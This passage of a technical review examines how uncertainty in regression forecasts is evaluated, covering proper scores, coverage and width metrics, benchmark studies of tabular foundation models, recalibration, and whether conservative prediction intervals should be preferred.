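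*Discussion of "Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts"* (Pinson and Tastu, 2014) shows with a small example that the CWC is not proper. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, mostly near the ends, with density $12(x-\tfrac12)^2$. The correct central 90 percent interval runs from 0.017 to 0.983, so its CWC is 0.966. A rival forecaster ignores the distribution and reports the whole range from 0 to 1 with probability 90 percent, and the single point 0.5 otherwise. These intervals also cover 90 percent of outcomes, but their CWC is 0.9, which is lower and therefore better. The interval score, for which lower is also better, ranks the correct interval first. It is 0.98 for the correct interval and 1.65 for the rival, because the single point misses by 0.375 on average and the score adds 20 times the size of each miss.

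The usual practice of reporting coverage and mean length side by side has the same problem as the CWC. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 60 percent of patients recover within 4 years and 80 percent within 5. Alice, a doctor, tells every patient 0 to 4 years. Her colleague Bob tells a random three quarters of patients 0 to 5 years and tells the rest that they will recover at once, an interval of zero length. Both doctors' intervals cover 60 percent of patients, but Bob's are shorter on average, at 3.75 years against 4.

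Any conformal method can return an empty or single-point interval with probability $1-p$ and otherwise raise the nominal level to $(1-\alpha)/p$, which restores the overall coverage. Whether this shortens the average interval depends on the errors. In a simulation with two-peaked noise, Min and colleagues reduced the mean length of 80 percent intervals from 21.9 to 21.3 while coverage stayed near 80 percent. With normal errors and a correct model, the same procedure at $p=0.95$ increases the mean length of 90 percent intervals from 3.29 to 3.68 standard deviations.

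Min and colleagues argue that a method could contain such randomness by accident, for example through a randomly trained estimate of the noise level, and that picking the best of several training runs would then look like progress. They propose measuring how much a method's interval for the same input varies between runs. This would expose Bob, but not the intervals with the smallest mean width in the two-group example, which are identical on every run and still give the hard group only 84 percent coverage despite being labeled 90 percent.

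## What experiments show about scores and coverage

On real data, the models with the best NLPD are often not the best calibrated. Recalibration, which adjusts a trained model's predicted distributions using held-out data, often improves coverage while leaving NLPD unchanged or worse.

### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN and TabICL, the pretrained models from earlier, are tabular foundation models, which predict outcomes in a new table without further training. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression* (Izbicki and Rodrigues, 2026) compared two versions of TabPFN and one of TabICL with 19 other methods on 39 datasets, using 50 to 20,000 training cases.

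With 1,000 training cases, the TabPFN versions had the best log-likelihoods, with average ranks of about 1.9. They ranked lower on calibration, which Izbicki and Rodrigues measured as the largest gap between the distribution of the PIT values and a uniform one. Their calibration ranks worsened from between 4.4 and 4.6 with 50 training cases to between 7 and 9 with 5,000 or more. The best-calibrated method at those larger sizes was usually a mixture density network, a neural network that is trained on the dataset itself and outputs a Gaussian mixture. Coverage of 90 percent intervals followed a similar trend.

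These ranks don't show how large the calibration errors were. On 5,000 test points, the largest gap for a perfect model averages about 0.012. A model with a largest gap of 0.03 would rank well behind it, although the share of outcomes below any predicted quantile would be off by at most 3 percentage points. The fall in TabPFN's rank may also partly reflect a more sensitive test, because chance hides most differences in calibration when test sets are very small.

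TabICL's rank depended on the score:

| TabICL's average rank | 1,000 training cases | 20,000 training cases |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Quadratic score | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Log-likelihood | 3.8 | 4.3 |

The quadratic score is $\int p(t)^2\,dt-2p(y)$, where $p$ is the predictive density and $y$ the outcome. It is proper, and even a very bad miss can't raise it above the integral. With 20,000 cases, TabICL had the best average rank of all methods on CRPS, but it did worse on log-likelihood than a neural network trained on each dataset. Izbicki and Rodrigues think the likely cause is that converting TabICL's quantiles into a density gives a rough result, whereas CRPS can use the quantiles directly. If so, part of TabICL's poor NLPD comes from the evaluation code.

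A method can also have both good scores and good calibration. In a test on about 500,000 galaxies, methods predicted redshift, a measure of distance, from brightness in five colour bands. TabPFN with 50,000 training galaxies beat every other method on all three scores, even when the others trained on all 500,000. Its calibration was competitive with the best of the other methods.

In their September 2026 results for ScoringBench, Landsgesell and colleagues rank 51 models on 101 datasets, with at most 2,400 training and 600 test cases in each of five splits. EXAONE Tabular and TabPFN-3 had the best average ranks on CRPS, at 8.72 and 8.73, while an older version of TabPFN averaged 18.21. Despite this gap of nearly ten places, the differences in score between these models were negligible by the benchmark's own measure of effect size.

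### Which scores rank models alike

A companion study by Landsgesell and colleagues standardised each score within each dataset and correlated the scores across models and datasets. Scores that use the predictive density agreed more with one another than with energy scores, the family that includes CRPS. NLPD is a limiting case of one of the density-based families, so a good rank on CRPS is weaker evidence of a good rank on NLPD than a good rank on another density-based score would be.

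Rankings of forecasts can change even within the energy family of scores. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one value, the energy score is the average of $|\text{error}|^\beta$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 2, and $\beta=1$ gives CRPS. The companion study compares several such forecasts of a sine curve. One is 0.1 too high everywhere, and another is exact except on a fifteenth of the range, where it is 2 too high. At $\beta=1$ they score 0.100 and 0.133, so the forecast with the small constant error ranks better. At $\beta=0.2$ they score 0.63 and 0.08, and the ranking reverses.

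Training on a score does not always give the best result on that score. Landsgesell and colleagues fine-tuned TabPFN (continued its training) with different energy scores. The version trained with $\beta=0.5$ was among the best at every value of $\beta$ they evaluated, while versions trained with larger values were often not the best on the score they were trained with. The researchers could not separate the effect of the score from that of other training settings. In practice, the training score is one more setting to choose on validation data.

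### Coverage error across levels

The companion study also measured coverage at six levels from 20 to 95 percent. Overcoverage on some datasets and undercoverage on others can cancel out in an average, so Landsgesell and colleagues took the absolute difference between measured and nominal coverage in each split and then averaged those differences. TabICL's coverage stayed close to nominal at all six levels. Most other models without a conformal correction had large errors, most visibly around the 60 percent level.

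Intervals of the wrong width should produce an error that peaks near 60 percent. The table gives the average absolute error for a calibrated model on 600 test points, and the expected error for two values of the scale factor $k$ when the errors are normally distributed.

| Coverage error, percentage points | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, 600 test points | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
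| $k=0.8$ | 3.9 | 7.5 | 10.1 | 10.5 | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| $k=1.25$ | 4.9 | 8.8 | 10.7 | 9.1 | 6.0 | 3.6 |

The first row comes from sampling error alone, so a model with an error of 1.6 points at the 60 percent level does as well as a perfect model would.

Conformal corrections that scaled the intervals by an estimate of each case's difficulty had low coverage error at every confidence level. Those that divided the cases into categories and corrected each category separately did much worse at high levels, probably because each category had few calibration cases. A category needs at least 39 calibration cases for both limits of a central 95 percent interval to be finite.

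In ScoringBench, adding a conformal correction to TabICL did not improve its interval score or other proper scores, and did not reliably reduce its absolute coverage error. TabICL's coverage was already close to the nominal levels, so there was little to correct. The correction can also discard information. On a toy problem with two-peaked outcomes, Landsgesell and colleagues found that every conformal version they tried lost the two peaks that TabPFN had captured. These versions treat the errors as independent of the inputs, which is false in the toy problem.

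### Recalibrating neural networks

Earlier neural networks needed more correction. Dheur and Ben Taieb's *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* (2023) tested three kinds of network on 57 tabular datasets, each with 135 to 50,000 cases. Two kinds predicted a mixture of three Gaussians, one trained on NLPD and the other on CRPS. The third predicted 64 quantiles. Calibration error was the average absolute difference between a quantile's level and the share of outcomes below that quantile.

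The average error was high on many datasets, but the paper is inconsistent about how many. It compares each network's error with 10,000 simulated errors for a calibrated model, and reports that the network's error exceeded all of them on most datasets. It then reports that, after correcting for 57 tests, calibration could be rejected on only 11 datasets. These statements can't both be right, because an error above all 10,000 simulated values would still be significant after the correction. The study shows that miscalibration was common, but 11 of 57 is not a reliable estimate of how common.

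Dheur and Ben Taieb then compared two approaches to fixing it. One adds a penalty for miscalibration to the training loss. The other is recalibration after training. Quantile recalibration, for example, computes the PIT values on a separate calibration set and estimates their distribution function $F_Z$. If the model's original distribution function is $F$, the corrected one is

$$F'(y)=F_Z\left(F(y)\right).$$

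If a model's predicted standard deviation is 80 percent of the true value and the errors are normal, only 90.6 percent of outcomes fall below its 95 percent quantile. Recalibration relabels the model's 98.0 percent quantile as the 95 percent quantile, because 95 percent of outcomes fall below it.

Recalibration after training gave significantly better calibration than the training penalties did, but it also had the benefit of a calibration set, 15 percent of the cases, that was not used for the penalised networks. For the two mixture networks, recalibration gave a worse CRPS than the penalties, partly because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty so that CRPS on validation data rose by no more than 10 percent. Combining the two approaches did not significantly improve calibration and made both CRPS and NLPD worse.

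The effect on NLPD depended on how the researchers estimated $F_Z$. Joining the sorted PIT values with straight lines made NLPD significantly worse, while a smooth curve improved calibration without a large increase in NLPD. A short calculation shows why the straight lines do so much harm. With $N$ calibration cases, the corrected density is the original density times the slope of $F_Z$, which is

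$$\frac{1}{(N+1)\,g}$$

in a gap of width $g$ between neighbouring PIT values. Some gaps are wide by chance. New outcomes fall in wide gaps more often than in narrow ones, and the density there is too low. If the original model was perfect, the correction worsens its expected NLPD by about $1-\gamma=0.42$ nats, where $\gamma\approx0.577$ is Euler's constant. A larger calibration set doesn't help, because all the gaps shrink together.

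A penalty of 0.42 nats is as large as the penalty for understating every standard deviation by about 41 percent. Yet the corrected intervals would have almost exactly the right coverage, and CRPS would barely change because the distribution function barely moves. A much worse NLPD after recalibration can therefore come from roughness in the new density, which is worth checking before concluding that the intervals are worse.

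### When calibration measures disagree

Wibbeke and colleagues compared evaluation measures by training ensembles of five neural networks on 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets, then ranking the datasets by how well the ensemble did on each measure. On the real data, the measures fell into two groups. RMSE, sharpness, NLPD, CRPS and the interval score produced similar rankings. Measures that compare stated and observed frequencies, or stated and observed error sizes within bins, formed a looser group. Correlations between the groups ranged from strongly positive to moderately negative.

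The disagreement between the two rankings is not surprising, because the study ranks datasets rather than models. RMSE, CRPS and NLPD all tend to be high where the outcome is hard to predict, but a model can be well calibrated on a hard dataset and badly calibrated on an easy one.

Their recalibration test is more relevant to someone choosing a model. They applied four recalibration methods to the ensembles and counted any change of more than 3 percent. The proper scores often barely changed, but for nearly every dataset and method, at least one measure improved while another got worse. A researcher who picked the measure after seeing the results could therefore present almost any of these recalibrations as a success.

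Wibbeke and colleagues also simulated predictions and degraded them in known ways. When they multiplied every stated standard deviation by 0.9, the frequency-based measures almost always detected the change, while the proper scores generally did not. The 3 percent threshold explains much of this difference. With normal errors, the change raises expected CRPS by only 0.26 percent and the 95 percent interval score by 2.2 percent, because most of each score comes from noise that no model can remove. A calibration error starts near zero, so even a small increase is a large percentage. Percentage changes in NLPD also depend on the units used.

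A small constant error in width is easier to detect with coverage than with NLPD. At $k=0.9$, the expected coverage of 90 percent intervals is 86.1 percent, and this shortfall reaches two standard errors at about 240 test points. The difference in NLPD from the true model reaches two standard errors at about 775 points.

The results of another simulated fault are harder to accept. The researchers multiplied every predicted mean by 0.9 and expected all measures to get worse. NLPD did, but the other proper scores often improved, which the paper treats as a mistake. The scores may have been right. Each simulated prediction was the true outcome $y$ plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and shrinking such a noisy prediction can bring it closer to the outcome. Its mean squared error changes from $\sigma^2$ to

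$$0.01\,\mathbb{E}[y^2]+0.81\,\sigma^2,$$

which is lower whenever the root mean square of $y$ is below about 4.4 times $\sigma$.

NLPD also succeeds in this test partly because of how the simulation works. For targets with a large range, the paper's formula makes about one in six standard deviations negative, and the simulation replaces these with a tiny positive number. The predictions with these tiny standard deviations start out almost exact. Multiplying them by 0.9 puts them an enormous number of stated standard deviations from the outcome, which NLPD penalises heavily.

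Wibbeke and colleagues recommend the expected normalised calibration error (ENCE). It sorts the test cases into $B$ bins by stated standard deviation and compares the stated and actual error sizes in each:

$$\text{ENCE}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\frac{\left|\text{RMV}_j-\text{RMSE}_j\right|}{\text{RMV}_j},$$

where $\text{RMV}_j$ is the square root of the average stated variance in bin $j$. Like the earlier coverage check in bins, it can reveal errors that cancel over the whole test set. But the paper describes it as also measuring accuracy, and it does not. The climatological forecaster from the earlier weather example, which ignores the day's conditions, has an expected ENCE close to zero on a large test set.

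ENCE also needs a lot of data. With ten bins and normal errors, a perfect model has an ENCE of about 0.06 on 1,000 test points and about 0.13 on 200. A model whose standard deviations are all 10% too small has an ENCE of 0.11 on an unlimited test set, so a perfect model tested on 200 points would typically have a higher ENCE. This fits the paper's finding that calibration measures become unreliable below roughly 500 to 1,000 cases. The other measure favoured in the paper, the coverage width-based criterion, detected the simulated faults well despite the flaws described earlier.

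### Ensembles and dropout intervals that leave out the noise

Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, measured the coverage and width of 95 percent intervals on nine regression datasets with ordinary test splits. On average, intervals from Gaussian processes and two versions of stochastic variational inference (which fits an approximate distribution over a neural network's weights) covered more than 95 percent of outcomes. Coverage for linear regression was within sampling error of 95 percent. Intervals from ensembles and dropout covered too few outcomes, and their coverage varied widely between datasets.

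How the researchers built the intervals probably explains much of the poor result for ensembles and dropout. For an ensemble, they trained 40 ordinary networks and used the 2.5 and 97.5 percent quantiles of the 40 predictions as limits. For dropout, they took the same quantiles from 200 passes through one network. As in the penguin example, these limits reflect how much the predictions disagree but leave out the noise in the outcome. For the three networks that predicted 129, 135 and 141 thousand dollars for a house, a normal 95 percent interval based on disagreement alone would cover only about 57 percent of sales, even if the combined variance from noise and disagreement were exactly right.

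The low coverage is therefore evidence against this way of building intervals, but only weak evidence about ensembles that also predict the noise. Coverage could be low on some of the nine datasets even where the average is good. Kompa and colleagues also chose the network settings by RMSE, which does not depend on the predicted spread.

### When the test data differ from the training data

The studies described so far mostly split each dataset at random, so the training and test cases came from the same distribution. In practice, the distribution often changes, as when a lender applies a house-price model to a new city. Kompa and colleagues studied such changes with image classifiers. In classification, a 95 percent prediction set replaces the interval. It is the smallest set of classes whose predicted probabilities add up to at least 95 percent, and its width is the number of classes in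 it.

One paper tested seven methods on handwritten digits that earlier researchers had rotated or shifted sideways. After a rotation of 15 degrees, every method's prediction sets still contained the correct digit for at least 95 percent of the images. Coverage then fell as the rotation increased, and recovered somewhat beyond about 120 degrees because digits such as 0 and 8 look the same upside down. Ideally, the sets would have grown as the images became less familiar. At 15 degrees, most methods' sets hardly grew, but those from stochastic variational inference grew to more than two digits on average, and this method kept higher coverage under larger changes. Overall, the paper found that the methods did not maintain their coverage on data that differed from the training data.

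That result comes from image classification, so it shows the likely direction of the effect in regression but not its size. The test case with normal errors shows how coverage and NLPD would respond to simple changes in the data. The model has the correct mean and a standard deviation of 1 on the original data, and its forecasts stay the same when the data change.

| Change in the new data | Coverage of 90 percent intervals | Model's expected NLPD | Best possible NLPD |
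|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Noise doubles | 58.9% | 2.92 | 2.11 |
| Outcomes rise by 1 | 73.6% | 1.92 | 1.42 |
| Noise halves | 99.9% | 1.04 | 0.73 |

Coverage falls when errors grow, whether from more noise or a biased mean, and rises when new outcomes are easier to predict. NLPD is harder to interpret when the data change. When the noise doubles, NLPD rises by 1.50 nats, but 0.69 of that comes from noise that even the best forecast would face. When the noise halves, NLPD improves by 0.38 nats even though the model is no longer calibrated. Comparing NLPD before and after a change can therefore mislead about whether the intervals still fit, so coverage on the new data is a more direct check.

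Recalibrating on the old data does not protect against these changes. It relies on how often past outcomes fell below each predicted quantile, and those frequencies no longer apply. The model in the table was perfectly calibrated before the change, so recalibration would have barely changed it, and its 90 percent intervals would still have covered only about 59 percent of outcomes once the noise doubled. Restoring the coverage requires outcomes from the new distribution or other knowledge of how the errors have changed.

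## Whether to prefer the more conservative of two similarly calibrated models

Two models can miss their nominal coverage by about the same amount, one with intervals that are too narrow and the other with intervals that are too wide. A calibration measure that ignores the direction of the error gives them similar scores. One argument is that the user should then choose the more conservative model, the one with wider intervals.

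### A choice between k = 0.9 and k = 1.1

In the test case with normal errors, let model A state 0.9 times the true standard deviation and model B 1.1 times. Both know the true mean. (They are unrelated to the models A and B that priced the five houses.)

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scale factor $k$ | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Coverage of 68 percent intervals | 63% | 73% |
| Coverage of 90 percent intervals | 86% | 93% |
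| Coverage of 95 percent intervals | 92% | 97% |
| Average distance from nominal, percentage points | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Expected NLPD above the minimum, nats | 0.0119 | 0.0085 |

At the 90 percent level, 13.9 percent of outcomes fall outside model A's intervals and 7.0 percent fall outside model B's. Both rates are a similar distance from the nominal 10 percent, but a user of model A sees about twice as many misses.

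Model B's expected NLPD is lower (better) by 0.0034 nats per test point, because the score penalises overconfidence slightly more than an equal excess of width. Model A scores better on the 68 percent of outcomes where the error is below 0.99 true standard deviations, but never by more than 0.20 nats. When the error is three standard deviations, model B scores better by 1.64 nats.

### Comparing two models on the same test points

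A difference in NLPD needs a standard error, and the right one comes from the differences at individual test points. Let

$$d_i=\log p_B(y_i\mid x_i)-\log p_A(y_i\mid x_i).$$

The average $\bar d$ is A's NLPD minus B's. If $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the $d_i$, the standard error of $\bar d$ is $s_d/\sqrt n$. Subtracting the two models' scores at each point removes most of the variation they share.

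For models A and B, $d_i=-0.2007+0.2041\,e_i^2$, where $e_i$ is the error in true standard deviations. The mean of $d_i$ is 0.0034 and its standard deviation is 0.29, so the expected difference reaches two standard errors at about 29,000 test points. Even with that many points, the observed difference would fall below two standard errors about half the time. An analyst who treated the two averages as independent would use a standard deviation of 1.05 per point instead of 0.29, and would need about 380,000 points to reach the same threshold.

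*Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015) recommends the paired calculation and applies it to two models of radon levels, one of which includes a measure of each county's uranium. The model with uranium had the better total log score by 10.2, with a standard error of 5.1. The paper also warns against using such scores to pick one model from a large number, because the best score will be partly due to luck.

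Pairing works for coverage too. Suppose that, of 1,000 test outcomes, 850 fall inside both models' 90 percent intervals, 30 only inside the first model's, 55 only inside the second's, and 65 outside both. The coverages are then 88.0 and 90.5 percent. McNemar's test compares them using only the 85 cases on which the models disagree. If the true coverages were equal, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 55 would have a probability of about 0.009. Treating the two coverages as independent would raise the standard error of their difference from 0.9 to 1.4 points, and the difference would no longer be significant.

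Models A and B have the same means, so B's wider interval always contains A's. McNemar's test would only confirm that B has higher coverage, which already follows from the widths. Test outcomes are needed to tell whether each model's coverage is above or below the nominal 90 percent. In 300 outcomes, A would miss about 42 and B about 21, while a calibrated model would miss 30. B's excess coverage reaches two standard errors at about 410 test points, and A's shortfall does so at 240, as given earlier. A few hundred points are therefore enough to show that A is overconfident and B conservative, but showing that B's coverage is closer to 90 percent than A's would take about 15,000.

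### Why no significant difference is not equality

With 1,000 test points, the standard error of the NLPD difference between A and B is 0.009, and a typical 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.015 to 0.021. This interval includes zero, but also differences six times as large as the true one. Whether a test finds a difference therefore depends as much on the size of the test set as on the models.

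To show that two models are similar, the analyst has to choose in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit in either direction. A test at the 5 percent level usually uses a 90 percent interval, which here would typically run from −0.012 to 0.018 nats. This interval supports the claim that the models differ by less than 0.02 nats, the penalty for overstating every standard deviation by 16 percent, but not the claim that they differ by less than 0.01.

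The standard error can itself be wrong. In *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison*, Vehtari (2025) compares models by leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores a model on each observation after fitting it to the others. He says the normal approximation is unreliable when the models make nearly identical predictions, a model is badly specified or there are few observations. In an example with 17 primate species, a model of the energy content of milk beat a baseline by 4.0 in total log score, with a standard error of 2.4. Under the normal approximation, this gives a probability of about 0.95 that the model predicts better. Vehtari doubles the standard error as a rough correction for the small sample, which lowers the probability to about 0.8.

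His sleep example shows how an inconclusive comparison can hide a large difference. Two models predicted the reaction times of 18 sleep-deprived people. One had a separate baseline for each person, and the other also had a separate rate of decline for each person. With normal noise, the second model was ahead by 13, with a standard error of 9.8, and two outliers made that standard error doubtful. With Student-t noise in both models, it was ahead by 45, with a standard error of 8.6.

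The companion paper, *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (2020), gives another reason for caution. Across datasets, the estimated difference between two models generally correlates weakly or negatively with the actual difference between the models fitted to each dataset, so the error in the estimate usually varies more than the estimate.

### The argument for the wider model

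The case for choosing model B rests on four premises:

1. The two models are similarly calibrated.
2. An outcome outside the interval costs more than extra width.
3. Errors in use tend to be larger than errors in testing.
4. The wider prediction is still useful.

A model with $k=1.2$ is about as well calibrated as model B, and one with $k=1.3$ is about as well calibrated as that, so a user who always chose the wider of two similar models would eventually end up with useless intervals. The nominal level gives the rule a stopping point. If one model falls short of that level and the other meets it, the argument supports choosing the one that meets it. If both meet it, the extra width only adds coverage beyond what the user asked for.

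*Scalable computation of prediction intervals for neural networks via matrix sketching* (Fishkov and Panov, 2022) accordingly favours narrower intervals once coverage is adequate. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection* (Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues, 2026) formalises a similar rule, minimising the expected size of the prediction set subject to a high probability that its coverage is at least the nominal level. Both rules reject model A for undercoverage and would replace model B with a model at $k=1.05$ if one were available.

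The cost of a miss is not by itself a reason to prefer model B. Suppose a buyer arranges credit before an auction, and the price is normally distributed with a mean of 135,000 dollars and a standard deviation of 12,000. Every 1,000 dollars of unused credit costs 10 dollars in fees, and every 1,000 dollars of shortfall costs 190 dollars in emergency borrowing. Raising the credit limit by 1,000 dollars therefore wastes 10 dollars if the price turns out lower and saves 190 if it turns out higher. The expected waste equals the expected saving when the probability of a higher price is 10/200, or 5 percent, so the best limit is the 95 percent quantile, which is the upper end of a central 90 percent interval.

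The table gives the expected cost of using that upper end, for this buyer and for two others with different borrowing costs. The last column is the cost if the buyer picks the best quantile from a calibrated model.

| Cost of a 1,000 dollar shortfall | Model A's limit | Calibrated limit | Model B's limit | Buyer's best limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $196 | $210 | $225 | $168 |
| $190 | $251 | $248 | $251 | $248 |
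| $500 | $365 | $325 | $302 | $291 |

All three buyers lose more from a shortfall than from the same amount of unused credit, but model B is better than model A only if a shortfall costs more than about 18.7 times as much as unused credit. The two models are practically tied for the buyer who pays 190 dollars, because the choice of a 95 percent quantile already accounts for the higher cost of a shortfall.

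The argument therefore needs a stronger premise, namely that a miss does more harm than the chosen level implies. This can happen when convention sets the level, often at 95 percent, or when the harm grows faster than the size of the miss, as when a large enough shortfall bankrupts the buyer.

If the errors in use have a standard deviation 10 percent larger than in testing, model B becomes exactly calibrated, while the coverage of model A's 90 percent intervals falls to 82 percent. B's advantage in NLPD rises from 0.0034 to 0.046 nats. If the errors are 10 percent smaller, A becomes exactly calibrated and B's 90 percent intervals cover 96 percent. Because the models are so close on the test data, the choice between them depends on whether errors are expected to be larger or smaller in use.

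A model's errors on new data exceed its residuals on its training data, but a held-out test already accounts for that, so this premise requires a further change between the test and the model's use. The experiments on shifted image data suggest that such changes usually lower coverage, though a measurement process can also improve, and a volatile market can calm down. Of the four premises, this one favours model B most, and whether to accept it depends on what the user knows about the application.

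Model B's intervals are 22 percent wider than model A's and 10 percent wider than they should be. Whether the extra width matters depends on the decision. Suppose a lender sends a surveyor to any house whose stated standard deviation exceeds 12,000 dollars, and the true standard deviations are spread evenly between 8,000 and 16,000 dollars. With a calibrated model, the lender would survey 500 of every 1,000 houses. With model B, it would survey 636, including 136 that didn't need it. With model A, it would survey only 333 and miss 167 that did.

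Patra, Hebbalaguppe and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Explicit Regularisation and Dynamic Data Pruning*, likewise consider underconfident image classifiers certainly preferable to overconfident ones. But if doctors review every negative diagnosis with a stated probability below 0.95, an underconfident model sends them cases it could have settled. Even if the doctors know that the true probability is at least the stated one, they still can't tell whether it exceeds 0.95.

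A conservative model's intervals can also be so wide that they are little more informative than intervals that ignore the inputs. On a wine-quality dataset, Fishkov and Panov compared an exact formula for 95 percent intervals with a faster approximation. The exact intervals were more conservative, covering 98 percent of outcomes with a width of 3.85 standard deviations of the target. The approximate ones covered 95 percent and were 3.08 wide, which made the exact intervals 25 percent wider. If wine scores were normally distributed, a 95 percent interval that ignored the inputs would be 3.92 wide, only 0.07 wider than the exact intervals.

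### Conservative posteriors in simulation-based inference

Scientists who use simulation-based inference make a stronger version of the argument. A simulator can generate data for any setting of its parameters, such as the mass of dark matter clumps near a stream of stars, but nobody can compute the probability of a given observation directly. Neural networks instead learn an approximate posterior distribution for the parameters from many simulations. The interval here is a credible region for a parameter, and coverage is the share of simulated cases in which the region contains the true value.

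Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, start from the view, associated with Karl Popper, that science advances by ruling out false hypotheses. An overconfident posterior can rule out the true value and mislead later research, while a conservative one only fails to rule out some false values. They call a method conservative at a given level if its expected coverage is at least that level, and argue that approximate posteriors should have this property however few simulations are available. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) repeats this argument and adds that perfect approximations are unachievable, but avoiding overconfidence is a realistic goal.

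Ordinary measures of accuracy can miss the difference between an overconfident posterior and a conservative one. Hermans and colleagues show one posterior that is too narrow and another that is too wide, and train a classifier to tell samples of each from samples of the true posterior. The classifier does equally well on both, so the two approximations are equally good by this measure. In tests on seven problems, they found that every method they tried could produce overconfident posteriors. Averaging several networks tended to raise coverage.

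Suppose a measurement has a normal error with standard deviation 1, and a scientist uses model A or B to rule out every parameter value outside a nominal 95 percent region. The scientist rules out the true value 7.8 percent of the time with A's width and 3.1 percent with B's. The scientist rules out a false value three standard deviations from the truth 89 percent of the time with A's width and 80 percent with B's. B therefore avoids nearly 5 wrong exclusions in 100 but misses about 9 more correct ones. B is the better choice if a wrong exclusion does more than about twice as much harm as a missed one. That seems plausible when later experiments can still exclude a false value but nobody will reconsider a true value that the field has discarded.

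Falkiewicz, Takeishi and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability*, define a measure for each view. Their calibration error averages the absolute difference between coverage and its nominal level. Their conservativeness error averages only the shortfalls:

$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max\left((1-\alpha_i)-c_i,\;0\right),$$

where $c_i$ is the coverage at level $1-\alpha_i$. At the 68, 90 and 95 percent levels, models A and B have calibration errors of 3.9 and 3.2 percentage points. Their conservativeness errors are 3.9 and 0. Anyone who adopts the one-sided measure has already decided in favour of B.

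A region that always contains everything also has a conservativeness error of zero. Hermans and colleagues point out that a method that returns the prior, without learning from the data, has exactly the right coverage. They recommend reporting the information gained over the prior alongside coverage. Falkiewicz and colleagues aim for the highest expected log density among posteriors that meet the coverage condition, which rules out both the prior and needlessly wide posteriors.

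### Leaving the margin to the user

The main objection to conservative forecasts is that the forecaster does not know the user's costs. In the auction example, a calibrated model lets each buyer choose a suitable quantile. The buyer who pays 40 dollars per 1,000 of shortfall takes the 80 percent quantile and expects to pay 168 dollars. The buyer who pays 500 takes the 98 percent quantile and expects to pay 291. If the forecaster gives everyone model B's upper limit, the first buyer's expected payment rises to 225 dollars, a third more than necessary, and the second's rises to 302.

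This is a good reason not to widen a calibrated model on purpose. It matters less when choosing between A and B, since neither is calibrated. The harm also depends on whether users know about the margin. A buyer who knows that B overstates every standard deviation by 10 percent can correct for it, but one who doesn't may add a second margin.

### Combining forecasts

Any safety margin in a forecast's uncertainty carries over to other forecasts that use it as an input. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the international guide to measurement uncertainty usually called the GUM, argues in an annex for realistic uncertainties rather than "safe" ones.

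How much margins compound depends on how people combine them. If ten independent costs each have a standard deviation that is 10 percent too large, the standard deviation of their total is also 10 percent too large. Margins do compound when a planner adds up ten upper limits. For ten independent normal costs with equal standard deviations, the sum of the 95 percent quantiles is above the total's mean by 5.2 of the total's standard deviations, while the total's own 95 percent quantile is only 1.64 above it. Margins also multiply when teams add them in succession. If five teams in a row each add 10 percent to the standard deviation they receive, the final standard deviation is 61 percent too large, and its 90 percent intervals cover 99 percent of outcomes.

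Overstating uncertainty can also make a combined estimate less precise. Suppose two laboratories measure the same quantity equally well, but one overstates its standard deviation by half. Weighting each result by the inverse of its stated variance gives that laboratory 31 percent of the weight instead of 50 percent. The combined estimate then has a standard deviation 7 percent larger than with equal weights.

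The same applies to understated uncertainty. After five successive 10 percent reductions in width, 90 percent intervals would cover only 67 percent of outcomes. The objection therefore supports using calibrated inputs, but gives no reason to prefer model A to model B.

### Recalibrating instead of choosing

If held-out data can show that A is too narrow and B too wide, the same kind of data can correct them. Dividing B's standard deviations by 1.1 gives exactly the same forecasts as dividing A's by 0.9, so there is no reason to prefer either model after recalibration.

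The correction factor has sampling error. Estimating it from $m$ independent errors adds about $1/(2m)$ nats to the expected NLPD. This is less than B's penalty of 0.0085 nats when $m$ exceeds about 60, so rescaling is then better on average than keeping model B as it is. If the models also differ in accuracy, rescaling both before comparing their scores avoids choosing a less accurate model because its intervals are wide.

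Wu and colleagues give an example in which the need for recalibration is much greater. They predicted the progression of diabetes in 442 patients with a Bayesian linear model whose prior was deliberately wrong. Its 80 percent intervals covered 49.2 percent of outcomes. Their conformal method, applied to the same model, covered 80.0 percent, with intervals nearly twice as wide. On a cancer-classification task, the uncorrected Bayesian sets covered too much, 98.9 percent against the same 80 percent target. The conformal method is supposed to keep true coverage at or above 80 percent in at least four runs out of five. With fewer than 80 calibration cases, that should put average coverage a few points above 80, so the diabetes result suggests a smaller margin than intended.

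A correction that aims exactly at the nominal level still falls short about half the time, so someone who accepts the argument for conservatism can aim higher. In *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, Pion and Vazquez (2025) keep a Gaussian process's predicted means and fit a new error distribution to its cross-validated errors. They also offer a conservative rule that sets the variance to an upper quantile of its plausible values instead of a central estimate.

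If errors are normal, a user with 100 calibration points who wants to be 90 percent confident of not understating the standard deviation has to add a margin of about 10 percent to the estimate. With 1,000 points, 3 percent is enough. Model B's excess width is therefore about right for someone with 100 calibration points and more than someone with 1,000 needs. Unlike a general preference for wider models, this margin shrinks as calibration data accumulate.

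### Conservative at 95 percent, overconfident at 99

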